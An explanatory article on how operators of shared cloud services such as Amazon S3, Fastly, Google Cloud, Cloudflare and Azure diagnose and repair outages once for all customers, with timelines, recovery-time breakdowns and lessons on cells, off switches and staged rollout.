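# How outages of shared cloud services are repaired once for all users, from Amazon S3 in 2017 and Fastly in 2021 to hosted AI models

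## Shared services and what a single repair means

Cloud computing is the practice of renting storage, computing power or finished software from an operator and using it over a network, instead of buying and running one's own machines. Operators provide much of this through shared services. A shared service is one running system that one operator maintains and many customers use at the same time. A newspaper and a bank may keep their files in the same storage system without knowing of each other. If the system fails, both lose access at the same moment, and when the operator repairs it, both regain access, usually without doing anything themselves. AI models that run on their developers' servers and take requests from many users are also shared services.

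### How many websites come to depend on one system

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs the Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores files that Amazon calls objects. Customers' programs send S3 requests to store, fetch, list or delete objects. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an index subsystem records where every object is stored and a placement subsystem finds room for new ones. Other Amazon services also keep data in S3, so when it stopped responding in 2017, customers had trouble starting new virtual machines and running code on Lambda, a service that executes programs on demand. A business can therefore depend on S3 without having signed up for it, if one of its suppliers uses it.

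A content delivery network, or CDN, keeps copies of web pages, images and video on servers in many places, so that a reader's request goes to a nearby machine instead of the website's own, which may be on another continent. Most readers therefore get a site's pages from the CDN. After an outage at the CDN operator Fastly in 2021, Angelique Medina of the network-monitoring firm Cisco ThousandEyes observed, in Capacity Media's *Fastly confirms software bug caused broad and severe outage*, that a few CDN and cloud providers carry much of the internet's traffic, so trouble at one of them can affect users all over the world.

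A website that relies on a shared service can go down on a day when its owner has changed nothing. The service's operator may have made a mistake, as when an Amazon employee mistyped one input to a maintenance command in 2017. Another customer may also set off the failure without doing anything wrong. In 2021, Fastly shipped software with a latent defect, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. According to Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, the trigger came almost four weeks later, when one customer made a valid change to its settings and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. Site owners could find little wrong in their own systems because the fault was in Fastly's. Microsoft's *Azure status history* states that customers could have done nothing to avoid or soften a failure of network gateways on its Azure cloud in September 2026.

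### Regions, control planes and cells

Because sharing spreads failures, operators divide their systems to limit the damage. The largest division is the region, a group of data centres in one area that the operator runs largely separately from its other groups. Amazon says it has 39 regions. Each contains several availability zones, which AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Route 53* describes as physically separate and isolated from one another, with fast network links between them. Amazon chose to keep its regions separate. When its engineers were preparing the second region, in Ireland, they considered running "one big S3" that customers could read and change from either side of the Atlantic. They realised that errors could then spread between regions and cause very large interruptions, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

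A cloud service is also divided into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane does the work customers use the service for, such as fetching an object from S3. The control plane configures and manages resources, for example by creating a storage container or starting a virtual machine. The terms come from network routers, where one part moves packets of data and another distributes the rules for moving them. Control planes have more moving parts, which makes them statistically more likely to fail, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. The data plane can depend on the control plane. In the Azure gateway incident, an overloaded control plane first made management operations unreliable. Some gateways that had restarted for an update then lost their connections because they could not fetch their configuration from the control plane.

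A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of its customers or requests and shares no state with the other copies. A routing layer sends each request to the right cell, for instance by customer number. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship and notes that if ten cells share the load and one fails, 90% of requests go through as before. Cells also help with repair, since engineers can rehearse recovery more thoroughly on a small unit than on a huge one. They don't protect against a defect that the operator has already installed in all of them, so AWS recommends making changes one cell at a time.

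### Who repairs, and for whom

In a single-point repair, the operator of a shared service restores it for all users without any action on their part. A replicated fault, by contrast, is a defect present in many separate installations, each of which somebody has to repair. A well-known recent example is the defective CrowdStrike security update of July 2024, which crashed Windows computers in organisations around the world.

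"Single" here means that one operator makes the repair, which often takes more than one technical action. To end the gateway incident, Microsoft had to undo a software change in the affected regions, of which it names 33, and it tried this in one region before moving on to the others. In 2017, Amazon had to restart two large subsystems and check the integrity of their records. An operator may have to repair thousands of servers, some in a worse state than others, but it has access to all of them and the authority to decide what to do without finding or persuading any other owner.

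Repairs also differ in whether they remove the underlying defect. A permanent fix does, while a mitigation typically leaves it in place. Mace's O'Reilly article *Generic mitigations* (2020) defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. A common kind is a rollback, which returns the software or its configuration to what Mace calls a "known-good state".

An incident at Gmail in April 2022 shows the difference between stopping the harm and permanently fixing the problem. According to Google's account, reproduced in *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of incident reports for research, engineers changed a configuration to improve performance. The change disrupted the way Gmail manages traffic, and some customers' mail arrived late. Google rolled the change back and restored service for everyone within 1 hour and 5 minutes. The rollback stopped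 the harm but also gave up the intended performance improvement. A permanent fix would have been a corrected version of the change that improved performance without delaying mail. The follow-up Google listed was a plan to release future changes in stages instead of everywhere at once.

When a new release causes an incident, engineers can roll back to the old version or deploy a corrected one. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), a study of 30 incidents based on interviews and published reports, found that engineers deployed a corrected version slightly more often. A rollback can remove good changes along with the bad one, and it does not undo what the bad version has already written to storage. One engineer in the study had correctly identified the cause but abandoned a rollback because corrupted data left in a cache made the old version look broken too.

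### Recovery time as a sum

Engineers usually divide the handling of an incident into phases. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, name detection, diagnosis and mitigation, with a written review, the postmortem, at the end. For customers, the time that counts runs from the first failed request to normal service, and for a shared service it is a sum:

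recovery time = time to detect + time to diagnose + time to apply the mitigation + recovery tail

The recovery tail is the time from when the cause is removed until the last affected users have normal service again. Microsoft's timestamps for the gateway incident are detailed enough to provide the values in the sum.

| Part of the sum | Interval (UTC, 30 September to 1 October 2026) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
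| Detect | 20:30 to 20:43 | 13 |
| Diagnose | 20:43 to 23:55 | 192 |
| Apply the mitigation | 23:55 to 02:15 | 140 |
| Recovery tail | none recorded | 0 |
| Total | 20:30 to 02:15 | 345 |

Diagnosis took more than half of the mitigation time, as 80 of the 140 minutes passed before the rollback began in the initial region. The parts overlap more than the table suggests, because engineers try remedies while they are still looking for the cause. Microsoft, for example, paused further gateway updates at 21:45, more than two hours before it settled on the rollback. Diagnosis can also take almost no time. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's cases, the engineers assumed that a failed software release was to blame, rolled it back and turned out to be right.

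The tail after the repair was zero here, at least to the minute, but it can last longer than the rest of the outage. Sillito and Kutomi observed that removing the original cause is sometimes not enough, because the failure has pushed other components into bad states that need their own repairs. An outage in October 2025 that began with DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, had three separate periods of impact. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the database's own error rates were raised for just under three hours, while the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half.

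The recovery time for a replicated fault has an additional term. The maker of the defective software may detect the fault, diagnose it and publish a correction once for everybody, but each owner then needs time to hear about the correction, reach the machines and apply it. If S is the time that all owners share and w(i) is the extra time that owner i needs, owner i recovers after S + w(i). Overall recovery is a curve showing the share of owners who have recovered by a given time, and it reaches 100% only when the slowest owner has finished.

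Suppose, as an invented example, that the maker publishes a correction two hours after a fault begins, half of 1,000 owners apply it within another three hours, and the last owner takes three weeks. Half of the owners recover within five hours, but the fault as a whole lasts three weeks and two hours. Publishing the correction instantly would cut two hours from each figure, a large reduction for the typical owner but a negligible one for the last. Regions and customers of a shared service also recover at different times (some of Azure's gateways reconnected at 22:36 by falling back on a stored configuration), but one operator can work on the whole recovery.

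Published outage durations do not all measure the same interval. *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of incidents at Microsoft, measures *time to mitigate*, a standard industry metric, from detection to resolution, which leaves out the time before anyone noticed the problem. For the gateway incident this would make a difference of only 13 minutes, but Sillito and Kutomi classed 11 of the 15 incidents they collected in interviews as detected late. Sources also differ on when an outage ended. Medina, whose firm watched the 2021 Fastly failure from outside, writes in *Inside the Fastly Outage* that it was resolved at about 10:50 UTC, while Fastly's own timeline gives 12:35 for "incident mitigated" and 17:25 for the start of the permanent fix.

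### What operators publish and what they leave out

Most of the public evidence on such repairs consists of the operators' own incident reports. Only the operators can see the true state of a system, and *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even they may not see all of it when the system is very complex.

Cloud operators publish reviews of only some outages. AWS commits itself to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant impact on customers and meets further conditions, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests. It has listed 18 summaries since 2011. A month after an outage in a single availability zone, Data Center Knowledge's *AWS outage aftermath* reported that no summary had appeared, and a spokesperson replied that the company does not publish one for every event. Microsoft sends its reviews to all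 affected customers but puts only some of them on its public page, according to its *After an incident*. Microsoft's *Azure status overview* says the public reviews cover incidents in which a customer's own precautions, such as a standby system, might not have been enough. Ranganathan and colleagues counted 156 high-severity incidents in three months on one Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Nearly all affected a single access point, so most would probably not have met a public threshold. Still, the public record is clearly a small sample of incidents, weighted towards the largest failures.

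Published reports often leave out details. Tran and colleagues found that many contain little more than a statement that the issue has been resolved. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 public reports to find 15 that suited their study. Most gave the cause and the mitigation but lacked detail on how engineers had detected and investigated the problem. Sillito and Kutomi attributed this to the purpose of such reports, which is often to reassure users that the problem is over. The missing detail makes recovery times hard to compare. Detection and diagnosis took 205 of the 345 minutes in the gateway incident, but outsiders could not work out those times from many other reports. The total times also don't show how long any particular customer was without service, as Microsoft explicitly warns its readers.

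Outside measurements fill some of the gaps. Talluri and colleagues collect complaints that users file on websites such as Downdetector, because an operator's incentives can distort its own record of outages. Complaints are also biased, since they depend on when users are awake. When GitHub, a service for storing and sharing program code, failed in July 2020, its staff were investigating by 4:06 UTC, but hardly anyone in Europe was awake to complain, and complaints grew only as the morning went on. An operator's live announcements can also fail along with the service. Amazon could not update the individual entries on its status page for the first two hours of the 2017 outage because the tool for doing so depended on S3.

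Public agencies test cars and investigate crashes, but Talluri and colleagues note that cloud services have no standard evaluation of this kind. This makes conflicting accounts of an outage harder to settle. When the Financial Times blamed AI for a December interruption of an Amazon tool that tracks customers' cloud spending, Amazon replied that an employee had misconfigured access controls. Readers had no third account from an investigator with access to the system.

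## Amazon S3 in 2017: restarting the failed parts

On 28 February 2017, S3 stopped working in Northern Virginia, Amazon's oldest cloud region, after an employee accidentally took too many working servers out of service. AWS reported no broken machines or defects in S3's software. Amazon restored S3 for all its customers by restarting two subsystems, which took longer than its engineers expected.

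### One wrong input

S3's billing system was running slowly that morning, and the S3 team was trying to find out why. At 9:37 Pacific Standard Time (PST), an authorized team member following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing uses. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. Amazon did not disclose exactly what the employee had mistyped, as WGBH (2017) noted, or how many servers the command removed.

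The extra servers supported the index and placement subsystems. A customer's request names an object but not the machines that store it, so S3 first looks up the object's location and other metadata in the index. According to AWS, S3 needs the index for all GET (fetch), LIST, DELETE and PUT (store) requests. Only PUT also needs the placement subsystem, because S3 must find room for the new object as well as record its location. Placement needs a working index, so the index had to be restored first.

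Both subsystems had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests in the region while they restarted. ThousandEyes (2017), which monitored S3 from outside, saw availability drop suddenly from normal levels to 0% at 9:40 and stay there for almost three hours. The firm took this as evidence against a deliberate flood of traffic, since damage from such attacks usually builds gradually and fluctuates.

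### Why Amazon could not simply undo the command

S3's engineers have routinely removed and replaced servers since the service launched in 2006, and they designed its subsystems to lose a significant amount of capacity with little or no effect on customers. On 28 February the loss was too large. AWS does not explain why the remaining servers could not keep the service running, but both subsystems needed a full restart, so putting the missing servers back would not have been enough.

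A restart stops a program, clears its working memory and starts it again from stored data. It can fix many kinds of faults, even when engineers don't know exactly what went wrong. But the program is unavailable while it loads and checks its data, which takes longer the more data there is. Before S3 could resume, Amazon had to check the integrity of the metadata. If the index had come back with wrong locations, S3 might have reported existing files as missing or treated occupied space as free.

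Amazon also had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously. Amazon originally designed S3 for tens of billions of objects, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). By 2017 S3 had just passed a trillion, one of its engineers recalls in All Things Distributed's *In S3 simplicity is table stakes* (2025). Other estimates from the time are higher.

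An earlier restart had also been slow. On 20 July 2008, a few internal messages with a single wrong bit spread false information about the system's state among S3's servers. According to Amazon's timeline, reproduced by Data Center Knowledge, the engineers considered several options and decided at 10:32 Pacific time to stop all communication between the servers, clear the system's state and start again. They had cleared it by 11:05, but restoring communication took until 14:20. Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Suffers Outage* (2008) reported that US service was back to normal by 17:00, more than eight hours after the trouble began.

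The 2008 restart removed the damage because clearing the state erased the false information. Amazon said afterwards that it had significantly reduced the time a complete restart would take, but the 2017 restart still took longer than expected. An estimate of restart time goes out of date as a service grows, unless engineers keep testing it.

### The order of recovery

| Time (PST) | Event | Time since the command |
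|---|---|---|
| 9:37 | The command removes too many servers | 0 |
| 11:37 | AWS can update its status page again | 2 h 00 min |
| 12:26 | GET, LIST and DELETE begin to return | 2 h 49 min |
| 13:18 | The index is fully recovered, and GET, LIST and DELETE work normally | 3 h 41 min |
| 13:54 | Placement is recovered, and PUT works normally | 4 h 17 min |

Amazon restored the index first and began serving requests as soon as part of it was ready. The rest of the index took another 52 minutes. Placement began recovering only once the index was working and took another 36 minutes, so customers who wanted to store files waited longest.

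AWS does not give separate times for detection and diagnosis, but its live announcements put an upper limit on their combined length. Staff at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, copied the announcements into a public bug report, *Aws reporting issues with s3*. At 11:35, AWS announced that it believed it understood the root cause and was working on a remedy. Detection and diagnosis had therefore taken just under two hours at most, and S3 took another 2 hours and 19 minutes to return to normal. More than half of the outage came after that announcement, whereas diagnosis took up more than half of the Azure gateway incident.

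Outside monitoring firms recorded the first improvement slightly later. ThousandEyes saw S3 return at 12:36, and Catchpoint saw it improve at around 12:45. The delay was probably because capacity returned gradually, since at 12:26 the index had only just enough to begin serving requests.

Some customers recovered together with S3. The website of Coursera, which offers online courses, came back at exactly the moment ThousandEyes saw S3 return. Others took longer. Iron.io, which runs computing jobs for software developers, had a backlog to work through. At 15:16, 82 minutes after S3 was back to normal, it announced in its incident report, *AWS S3 is down now causing job processing issues* (2017), that it had "almost fully caught up". According to Mozilla's bug report, Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which tests program code, were still partly down after AWS had announced full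 recovery.

According to MediaPost, the analyst Trip Chowdhry of Global Equities Research estimated that Amazon's customers lost about five hours, because they had to restart their own services once S3 was back. The estimate seems realistic for some of them, given Iron.io's five hours and 39 minutes. Amazon restored S3 for everyone without customers' help, but some customers still had to restore the services they had built on it.

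### A status page that depended on S3

Until 11:37, AWS's status page, the Service Health Dashboard, kept showing green symbols for services that were down, because its administration console depended on S3. Half an hour into the outage, engineers in the Outages mailing list thread *Amazon S3 down* (2017) were confirming to each other that S3 had failed completely, while the page still showed it as healthy. Amazon posted status updates on Twitter and in a banner at the top of the page instead.

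The dashboard covered all of Amazon's regions, but its console relied on Northern Virginia alone. *Lights out at Amazon* (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2017) pointed out that customers elsewhere therefore lost up-to-date information too. Down Detector and Isitdownrightnow, two unofficial websites where people check whether a service is working, also had trouble.

With little information available, some outsiders guessed wrong about the cause. Rash (2017), in *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash*, suspected a faulty router. ThousandEyes came closer, suggesting an internal network problem, possibly a misconfiguration. Amazon got the dashboard working about 50 minutes before the first S3 requests succeeded, so it must have found a way around the dashboard's dependency on S3. It then changed the console to run in several regions.

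### Who was affected and what it cost

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies listed dozens of affected organisations, including Slack, Trello, GitHub, Expedia, the academic library JSTOR and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It estimated that about 148,000 websites relied on S3. ThousandEyes explained that a site stored entirely on S3 became unavailable, while one that kept only its images there loaded slowly or incompletely. A site could also fail completely if S3 held something essential, such as its customer records. Mozilla temporarily had to block changes to its program code.

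Apica's *How E-Commerce Sites Were Affected by the Amazon S3 Outage* (2017) covers 100 large online retailers. Apica, which sells website monitoring, found that 54 of their sites slowed down by at least 20%, and that the affected sites took an average of 42.7 seconds to load, 29.7 seconds longer than usual. Apica later withdrew its finding for Victoria's Secret as a false alarm, so the count is slightly too high. The fashion retailer Express had a working backup for its own use of S3, but Apica's checks of its site still failed because of outside services on the page, mostly for advertising and analytics.

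The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Cyence, a startup that modelled the economic impact of cyber risks. It put the cost at $150 million for companies in the S&P 500 and $160 million for US financial services companies (Axios, 2017). Adding the two figures would count large financial companies twice. The figures also leave out many smaller businesses, including credit unions whose suppliers used Amazon's cloud (Data Center Knowledge, *AWS Outage that Broke the Internet Caused by Mistyped Command*). Because they come from a model and not from reported losses, they indicate at most a rough order of magnitude.

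Amazon's service agreement promised 99.9% uptime, according to ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage*. That allows about 40 minutes of downtime in a 28-day February, but customers in Northern Virginia could not even read their files for 169 minutes.

### What Amazon changed

By the time Amazon published its report on 2 March, it had already changed the tool behind the command. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. The minimum would have stopped the command of 28 February, and slower removal gives engineers time to notice mistakes that the minimum does not catch. The restart had been only a mitigation, because it got S3 working again but left the tool able to do the same damage until Amazon added the new limit as a permanent fix. Amazon also began to check its other tools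 for similar gaps.

These changes prevent only one particular fault. The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began in the same region but had a different cause. A faster restart helps whatever the cause, and Amazon promised to work on that too. It had already divided parts of S3 into cells and had planned to divide the index further later in 2017, but it brought that work forward after the outage.

AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* explains that cells should speed up recovery because engineers have fewer machines to examine and repair when a failure is confined to one cell. Each cell also has a maximum size, and the service grows by adding cells, so the time to restart one cell stays predictable. Suppose an index takes 100 minutes to load and check its records. If the number of records doubles, a restart at the same speed takes 200 minutes. If the added records go into a second cell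 instead, both cells can restart in parallel in 100 minutes, and if only one fails, half of the records remain available.

Limiting the size of cells also makes rehearsals more practical, since AWS considers it impractical to regularly simulate the entire load of a very large service. AWS gives reasons for using cells but no recovery times from before and after such a split, so how much time the change saved S3 is unknown.

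### How much a typing error explains

The press blamed the outage on a typo. King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, wrote that it takes no virus or organised attack to bring down the internet: "A typo will do the trick." McKenzie, in *Beyond the Typo*, objects that the wrong input only triggered the outage. He compares the popular account to blaming the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US on a man in Cleveland who switched on his air conditioner when the grid was already at its limit. In his view, the real cause was a system so large and interconnected that even excellent engineers could not predict its behaviour.

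Amazon's account largely supports McKenzie. The outage would not have happened that morning without the wrong input, but the same input would have done little harm if the tool had enforced a minimum capacity. AWS faults the tool for allowing too much capacity to be removed too quickly. The outage lasted more than four hours because of the size of the index, the necessary checks and the lack of a recent full restart, not because of the typing error.

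The S3 team had already planned to divide the index further, partly to improve recovery, but the outage came before the work was due to start. McKenzie therefore goes too far when he suggests that nobody at Amazon had considered what would happen if the index failed.

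## Removing a bad configuration: Fastly in 2021 and later cases

S3 failed in 2017 because it had lost working servers. Fastly in 2021, and Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025, still had all their servers but failed because those servers had received a setting or a data file that their software could not handle. A configuration is the set of values a program reads while it runs, such as a customer's rules for storing pages or a list of addresses to block. Operators can change these values without installing new software, often across a whole network in seconds. They repair the service by removing the bad values, which is usually quick once they have identified them.

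### One customer's change at Fastly

Fastly began deploying the software with the latent defect on 12 May 2021. Early on 8 June, one customer's valid settings change triggered the defect, and 85% of the network began returning errors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution listed The New York Times, the Guardian, Twitch, Reddit and the British government's homepage among the unreachable sites. Medina pointed out that customers change their settings all the time. Two days after the outage, Fastly had not said which setting was involved.

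| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 09:47 | Errors begin around the world | 0 |
| 09:48 | Fastly's monitoring detects them | 1 |
| 09:58 | Fastly publishes a status notice | 11 |
| 10:27 | Engineers identify the customer's configuration | 40 |
| 10:36 | Services begin to recover | 49 |
| 11:00 | Most services have recovered | 73 |
| 12:35 | Fastly records the incident as mitigated | 168 |
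| 17:25 | Fastly begins deploying the permanent fix | 458 |

Diagnosis took 39 of the 49 minutes before services began to recover. Detection took one minute, and recovery began nine minutes after the engineers found the configuration. Rockwell does not describe the search, but it was probably hard because engineers facing a sudden failure often suspect their latest release, and the faulty release was almost four weeks old. The trigger was also a single valid change by one of Fastly's many customers.

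Fastly mitigated the outage by disabling the customer's configuration, but the defect remained in the software running on its network. Until the corrected software was deployed, another customer with the same combination of settings could presumably have triggered the defect again. Fastly began deploying the correction 4 hours and 50 minutes after it recorded the incident as mitigated. Rockwell does not say when the deployment ended.

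Rockwell also writes that 95% of the network was operating normally within 49 minutes. This seems to conflict with his timeline, in which services only began to recover after 49 minutes and most were back after 73. Both statements could be true if "network" means Fastly's servers and "services" means customers' sites, which may have needed longer, but he doesn't define either word. Medina, measuring from outside Fastly, saw the repair take effect just before 10:50, about an hour after the outage began. For most users, an hour or slightly more is therefore a better estimate of the outage's length than 49 minutes.

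### A file that grew too long at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network like Fastly's and also protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, most of the traffic through its network stopped. Prince (2025) gave the company's account that day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* and called the outage Cloudflare's worst since 2019.

The fault began in Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each request came from an automated program, or bot, rather than a person. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called features, and a file lists which features to use. Cloudflare generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to every server, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

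At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, to control queries more finely and keep one user's bad query from disturbing other users. The database stores its data in underlying tables on many machines and presents them to users through a second set of tables. A request for a list of columns had returned only those in the second set, but after the change it also returned those in the underlying tables. The query that built the feature file did not specify which set to use, so many features appeared in the file more than once.

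The software that reads the file reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare's proxy is the program that handles every request passing through its network. The error crashed the newer version of the proxy, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real people.

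The mechanism is clear, but the exact size of the file is not, because Prince's figures are not quite consistent. He writes that Cloudflare was using about 60 features and that the file doubled, which would make about 120, well under the limit of 200. Elsewhere he writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but it would have had to more than triple to exceed the limit.

Cloudflare was updating the database's permissions one part at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the database. If that part had been updated, the query produced a bad file; otherwise it produced a good one. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Once the update had reached the whole database, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

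This pattern misled Cloudflare's engineers. Systems do not normally recover from an internal error every few minutes, but attacks can come in waves, so staff suspected a flood of hostile traffic. There had recently been several very large ones. ThousandEyes had used similar reasoning in 2017 to argue that S3 was not under attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, also went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both the network and the status page.

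For a while, the engineers also mistook the first visible symptom for the cause. Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, was returning errors, so they tried redirecting its traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by letting Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the failing version of the proxy. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger.

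They then stopped the system from making and distributing new files, because another bad file could have replaced a good one within minutes. Next, they manually queued an older file known to be good for distribution and forced the proxy to restart. They had tested the old file by 14:24 and sent it to the whole network by 14:30, when most traffic flowed again. The remaining systems took until 17:06 to recover, partly because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard.

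After the engineers had identified the file as the trigger, restoring an old version took 53 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that the company published a month after the outage, partly explains the delay. Cloudflare's security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that were down. Customers who were not already logged in also could not change their settings to work around the outage, because the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed.

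Cloudflare's figures give different lengths for the outage. Prince's text puts the start at 11:20, but his timeline puts it at 11:28, when errors first appeared in customers' traffic. Measured to 14:30, the outage lasted 3 hours and 10 minutes from the first time or 3 hours and 2 minutes from the second. Cloudflare's later plan gives about 2 hours and 10 minutes and does not explain the difference.

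### Off switches

Operators can prepare for a bad change by building an off switch, a setting that disables one function and leaves the rest of the service running. Engineers then don't have to write and test a fix while customers wait. Google already had such a switch when Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a latent defect much like Fastly's.

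The defect was in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to it. Google installed the code one region at a time as a precaution, but the new check ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy appeared during the rollout, so the rollout did not expose the defect. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy entered the database with some fields unintentionally left blank. Because quotas apply worldwide, the database copied the policy to all regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use a value that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

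Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The off switch, which Google calls a "red-button", was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) gives the same times. Smaller regions recovered first. The large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting servers overloaded the database they all needed.

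Google's switch took effect everywhere 30 minutes after diagnosis, while Fastly's services began to recover nine minutes after its engineers had found the configuration. Google does not explain why a switch built in advance took 15 minutes to prepare and another 15 to distribute. It does say that the code lacked two other precautions, proper error handling and a feature flag, which is a setting that turns on a new function for a few users at a time. With a flag, Google could have turned the code on for its internal projects first, and it believes it would have caught the defect before any customer noticed.

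According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), some requests got no answer, while others returned an error or were refused, depending on the region and how far the permission check had got. The music service Spotify mostly received refusals, as if its users lacked permission. ThousandEyes put the outage at roughly 18:00 to 20:40 UTC, while Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists it at 7 hours and 27 minutes. Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had also taken down the system behind its status page, as had happened to Amazon in 2017.

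An off switch can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. To inspect larger requests, it gradually rolled out an increase in the amount of data its firewall holds in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so the engineers disabled it with the firewall's off switch.

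Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers had used the switch several times before, following a standard procedure, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later step looked for the rule's result, found nothing, and failed. This error had been in the code for many years. The failure affected only customers on the older proxy who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The newer proxy is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake.

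*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog that comments on published incident reports, still defended off switches. The blogger calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches" because every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways, and engineers can respond better if they can change its behaviour while it runs. The argument holds up well, since Cloudflare had used the same switch to end earlier incidents. But an off switch is also code, and engineers have to test it separately on each type of rule it can disable.

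### The same channel carries the fault and the repair

The December outage lasted 25 minutes. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. At 09:11 the engineers reversed it through the same channel, and by 09:12 all traffic was back to normal.

The four outages divide as follows, in minutes.

| Outage | Detect | Diagnose | Apply the mitigation | Recovery tail | Total |
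|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly, June 2021 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 119 | 168 |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 | 8 | 30 | up to 120 | up to 160 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 | 126 | 53 | 156 | 338 |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

Google's figures are approximate, and Cloudflare's November figures count from 11:28. The 21 minutes in December include both finding the cause, which Cloudflare says it did soon after the change, and preparing the reversal. Cloudflare's own security systems slowed its engineers down in both November and December.

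A fast channel saved the operators relatively little time. In November, distributing the tested file took six minutes of a main outage that lasted about three hours. In December, sending out the reversal took one minute of a 25-minute outage. If Cloudflare's channel had needed ten minutes instead of one, that outage would have lasted 34 minutes. The same speed did far more harm when the bad change was sent out, because the change reached every server before the first alert at 08:50.

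### The case for staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator applies a change to a small part of the system and checks for problems before moving on to the next part. Cloudflare already released its software this way. New versions went first to its own employees' traffic, then to a growing share of customers, starting with free customers, and the system could automatically reverse a release if it detected a problem. Cloudflare sent out configuration changes without any of these steps, through a system called Quicksilver that reaches 90% of its servers within seconds.

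Staging a rollout limits the number of customers affected by a bad change, even when it does not shorten the repair. Suppose Cloudflare had sent the December change to 1% of its servers and waited ten minutes. The alerts came three minutes after the real change. They might have taken longer with only 1% of the errors, but the rollout would have paused and 99% of the servers would never have received the change, even if the engineers had needed the full 25 minutes to reverse it.

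Operators of security services reasonably object that attackers don't wait for a staged rollout to finish, and that websites lack a new rule's protection until it reaches the servers in front of them. Prince considers it critical to distribute the bot-detection file often and fast. If a staged rollout took 30 minutes, Cloudflare could still start sending a new file every five minutes, with several rollouts in progress at once, but each file would be half an hour old when it reached the last servers. Customers also expect their own security settings to take effect quickly. When changes to some firewall rules were slow to spread on 25 November 2026, Cloudflare logged the delay itself as an incident, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026).

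This reply does not justify the speed of the change that brought down the network in December. That change turned off a testing tool that nobody needed, so it could have waited for days. It spread everywhere in seconds because the system that carried it had no gradual mode. The urgent change, the larger memory limit that protected React users, went out gradually. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant distribution is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

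Cloudflare had a better reason to distribute the November file quickly, but it could have prevented that outage without slowing distribution. The proxy could have checked each new file on arrival and kept the old one if the new one was too long. Engineers call this failing stale. If no usable file is left, the proxy can either fail open, letting traffic through without a bot score, or fail closed, refusing the traffic. Failing open keeps websites available but may let attackers in, so Cloudflare planned to give customers the choice for some services.

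Staged rollout also misses some defects. Google's faulty code passed through a region-by-region rollout because nothing triggered it, and Fastly's was on the network for almost four weeks before anything did. The operator therefore also has to roll out in stages the data or settings that could trigger such defects. After its outage, Google promised to copy data globally in stages, even where the business wants it everywhere at once.

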